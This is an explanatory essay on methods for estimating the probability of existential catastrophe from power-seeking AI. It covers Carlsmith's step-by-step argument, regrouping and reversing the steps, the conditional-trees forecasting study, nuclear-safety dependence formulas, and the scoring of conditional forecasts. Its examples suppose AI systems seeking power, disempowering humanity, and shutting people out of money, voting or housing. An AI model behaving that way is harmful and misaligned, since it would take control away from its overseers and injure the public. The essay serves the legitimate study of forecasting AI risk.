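The two questions have to be about the same event. The answer to "How likely are all six steps to come true?" should match the product, whereas "How likely is an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI?" may reasonably get a higher answer. Order also matters, because a person who has just multiplied six numbers knows what the direct answer is supposed to be. Asking half of the group for the direct estimate first would at least show how much the order matters. Any question about a difference between the two estimates should include reasons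 why either might be wrong. The one Good Judgment put to its superforecasters included only reasons why a product might be too low.

If the estimates still differ, the person can work out which steps could account for the difference. Suppose someone multiplies Carlsmith's numbers to get 5.1% but believes the total is 10%. Raising step two, four or six alone to 100% would bring the total to only 6.4%, 7.9% or 5.4%, respectively. Raising either step three or step five from 40% to 78% would bring it to 10%. The person can then ask whether 78% seems right for either step, or whether several steps should each rise a little. If none of these changes seems right, the person has reason to doubt the direct estimate of 10% instead.

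### Regrouping and reversing the steps

Since a longer list tends to give a lower total, one check is to shorten it. The appendix to Carlsmith's report has a three-step version:

1. APS systems become feasible by 2070: 65%.
2. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, given step one: 35%.
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe, given steps one and two: 20%.

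These multiply to 4.6%, and the six steps to 5.1%. Both are "about 5%", but the short list should have a total at least as high as the long list's, because it drops the step about incentives and so covers every world that the long list covers and some others. Changing the 20% to 23% would fix this. The difference is within the rounding of his numbers, but it shows how regrouping can detect inconsistencies, since the chain rule limits how the totals can differ when one list is a shorter version of another.

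Carlsmith also turned both lists around, so that they describe things going well. The short positive version gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, 65% that alignment won't be much harder if they are, and 80% that no catastrophe follows if both of those hopes fail. Here only one of the statements has to be true, so multiplying the three numbers would be a mistake (it gives 18%). The right calculation adds up the ways to be safe:

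0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95

This wording might help someone who is reluctant to assign high probabilities to disaster, but it makes the conditions harder to follow. In the last step of the six-step positive version, the estimator must suppose "not (1 or 2 or 3 or 4 or 5)", where each numbered claim is itself a negative.

He doubted that any of this removed much bias, but he found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful". He thought splitting the argument into many more steps might also be valuable, since a single step can hide several things that all have to happen, but he did not try it. A researcher could test this better by giving the short list to one group and the long list to another, so that nobody could adjust one set of estimates to match the other.

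The chain rule holds in any order, so a researcher can also start from the end and ask how likely it is that all six steps were true if AI systems do cause this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Dividing the product of the six estimates by the answer gives the total risk, including the routes that skip a step. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for those routes implies an answer between 72% and 84%. Someone who agreed with his six numbers but answered 50% should put the total at about 10%. People may find this easier than estimating the risk from all the other routes, because they can picture one catastrophe and ask how it probably came about.

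### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked for conditional probabilities to find events before 2100 that would change people's minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by then. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They did not split the argument into steps that all had to be true.

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift their estimate a lot. The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions and, after a quick screening, asked two groups about the most promising ones. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had already been through the institute's adversarial collaboration, were to spend about 20 minutes on each question.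 Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered three or six. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

For each event, people gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The survey did not ask for the probability of extinction if the event did not happen, but that follows from these two answers and the person's overall estimate. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% overall. They gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would, by 2030, shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or housing, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happened. Cases where the event happens therefore contribute 0.05 percentage points (0.5% × 10%), half of the overall estimate, so the probability of extinction without the event must be about 0.05%.

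The next table gives the average answers for five events. A multiplier of 2 means that the event would double a person's estimate of the risk.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, movement or housing by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
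| Developers shut down a costly AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| High AI investment with poor signs on safety by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

The average of 13 in the first row is almost entirely due to the person just described, whose multiplier was 100. Three others said the event would not change their estimate. The last row is an example of people reading a condition differently. The absence of aligned AGI made the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken it as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind.

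The survey checked each set of answers as people entered it. The chance of the event times the chance of extinction given the event can't exceed the overall chance of extinction, and anyone whose answers broke this rule had to reconsider. The superforecaster with the 100-fold multiplier could have given a conditional estimate of up to 20%. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. But the check detects only conditional probabilities that are too high. A person who ignores the event and repeats their overall estimate always passes, because multiplying that estimate by a probability can't make it larger. A multiplier of 1 was common on the superforecasters' questions, and the check can't distinguish people who thought the event irrelevant from people who failed to take it into account.

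Seven of the superforecasters then took a harder survey. For each of the 16 possible combinations of four events, they gave the probability that it would come about and the probability of extinction if it did. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the form showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied. The group's estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four bad events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Because the combinations cover every possible future, the total covers the whole risk, while the product of a single chain gives only a lower bound. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added event, so six steps would need 64.

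Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold since the first survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues thought that working through the combinations might have caused the increases, but so might events in the seven months or more between the surveys.

The conditional answers were not always stable. Superforecasters had answered most of the questions once before, in about a minute each. The correlation between their quick and slow conditional probabilities was only 0.2 for events up to 2030, but 0.92 for later events. At least one question was reworded in between, which may explain some of the difference.

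The study's main result is that questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. "Informative" means that the superforecasters expected the answers to change their own estimates more. The result doesn't show that their estimates would be right, before or after such a change.

### Dependence formulas from nuclear safety

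Engineers who estimate how often people make mistakes in nuclear power stations have a shortcut. They often know roughly how often an operator gets a task wrong, but need to know how often the operator gets it wrong after already making a mistake on the task before. Swain and Guttmann's method, which they published in its final form in 1983, converts the first number into the second. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between the two tasks, and each level has a formula. All five have the same form, with *N* for the marginal error rate and *w* for a weight between 0 and 1:

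conditional error rate = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *N*

The formula moves the marginal rate part of the way towards certainty. The table gives the weights, the result for a task that goes wrong 1% of the time, and the result of applying the same level to every step of an AI argument. The last column uses the earlier marginal probabilities of 65%, 52%, 23%, 16%, 6.3% and 6%, which are those of someone who agrees with Carlsmith's 5.1%.

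| Level of dependence | Weight | Conditional rate if the marginal rate is 1% | Multiplied estimate for the six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.005% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 0.02% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 0.14% |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 5.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 65% |

The choice of level affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. "High" gives nearly the right total, but only by luck. It puts the probability of the first four steps together at about 18%, which is impossible because the marginal probability of step four alone is 16%. "Complete" gives a total of 65%, but the total can't be more than the marginal probability of step six, which is 6%.

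No single level of dependence would work for every step, because the weights that reproduce Carlsmith's own numbers are 58%, 22%, 58%, 36% and 95% for steps two to six. Someone using the method here would need to judge separately how strongly each step depends on all the steps before it, whereas the formulas were made for the influence of one action on the next. That seems hard to judge without already having the conditional probability in mind. The formulas also can't lower a probability, so they don't fit a step that becomes less likely when the earlier ones come true, such as wide deployment after developers have found alignment to be hard.

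The weights are a matter of judgment even for power stations. Yang and Park set out to revise those in Swain and Guttmann's method, usually abbreviated THERP, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. AI arguments have no comparable experiments to draw on, but the habit of asking, for every pair of failures, whether the second is independent of the first does carry over. The levels also give a rough sense of scale, since even "low" dependence makes a 1% error about six times as likely after an earlier failure.

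### Scoring conditional forecasts

All these procedures can make a person's estimates more consistent, but it is hard to tell whether they make estimates of AI risk more accurate, because a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. On Carlsmith's numbers, the condition for step four has a 21% chance of occurring, and the condition for step six has a 5.4% chance. If the condition for step six did occur, humanity would have permanently lost power, and probably nobody would be scoring forecasts. A forecaster who knows this has little incentive to think hard about step six.

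The other two numbers in the four-answer test, the marginal probability of a step and the probability that the earlier steps hold, can be scored by 2070 whatever happens, short of a catastrophe. But a person can score well on both and still give poor conditional probabilities.

Conditions that come true soon are easier to study. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reviews questions from the months before the 2020 US election about figures such as GDP, total Covid deaths and the level of the stock market if Trump won and if he didn't. Only the forecasts for a Trump loss could be scored. By the end of 2022, two of the five had done better than chance on a standard scoring rule. Five results are too few to judge by, and forecasts of the economy and the pandemic might have been just as poor without a condition attached.

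Conditional forecasts can be useful even when they haven't been scored for accuracy. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends them for very long-run questions, where markets can't arrive at good forecasts, because they make people's vague models of the world easier to inspect. For example, two people who give the same total probability may disagree about every step, which is useful to know regardless of who is right.

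To show that one way of asking gives more accurate answers than another, researchers would have to assign people at random to different formats and then wait for the conditions to come true. In 2024, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts, and that they did not know whether people make them accurately. Their study did not compare formats. They propose going back to their participants once the 2030 questions have resolved, to test whether people correctly predicted how far their estimates of extinction would move. They have also run a version of the method on baseball games, where the conditions come true within hours and anyone can check the result.
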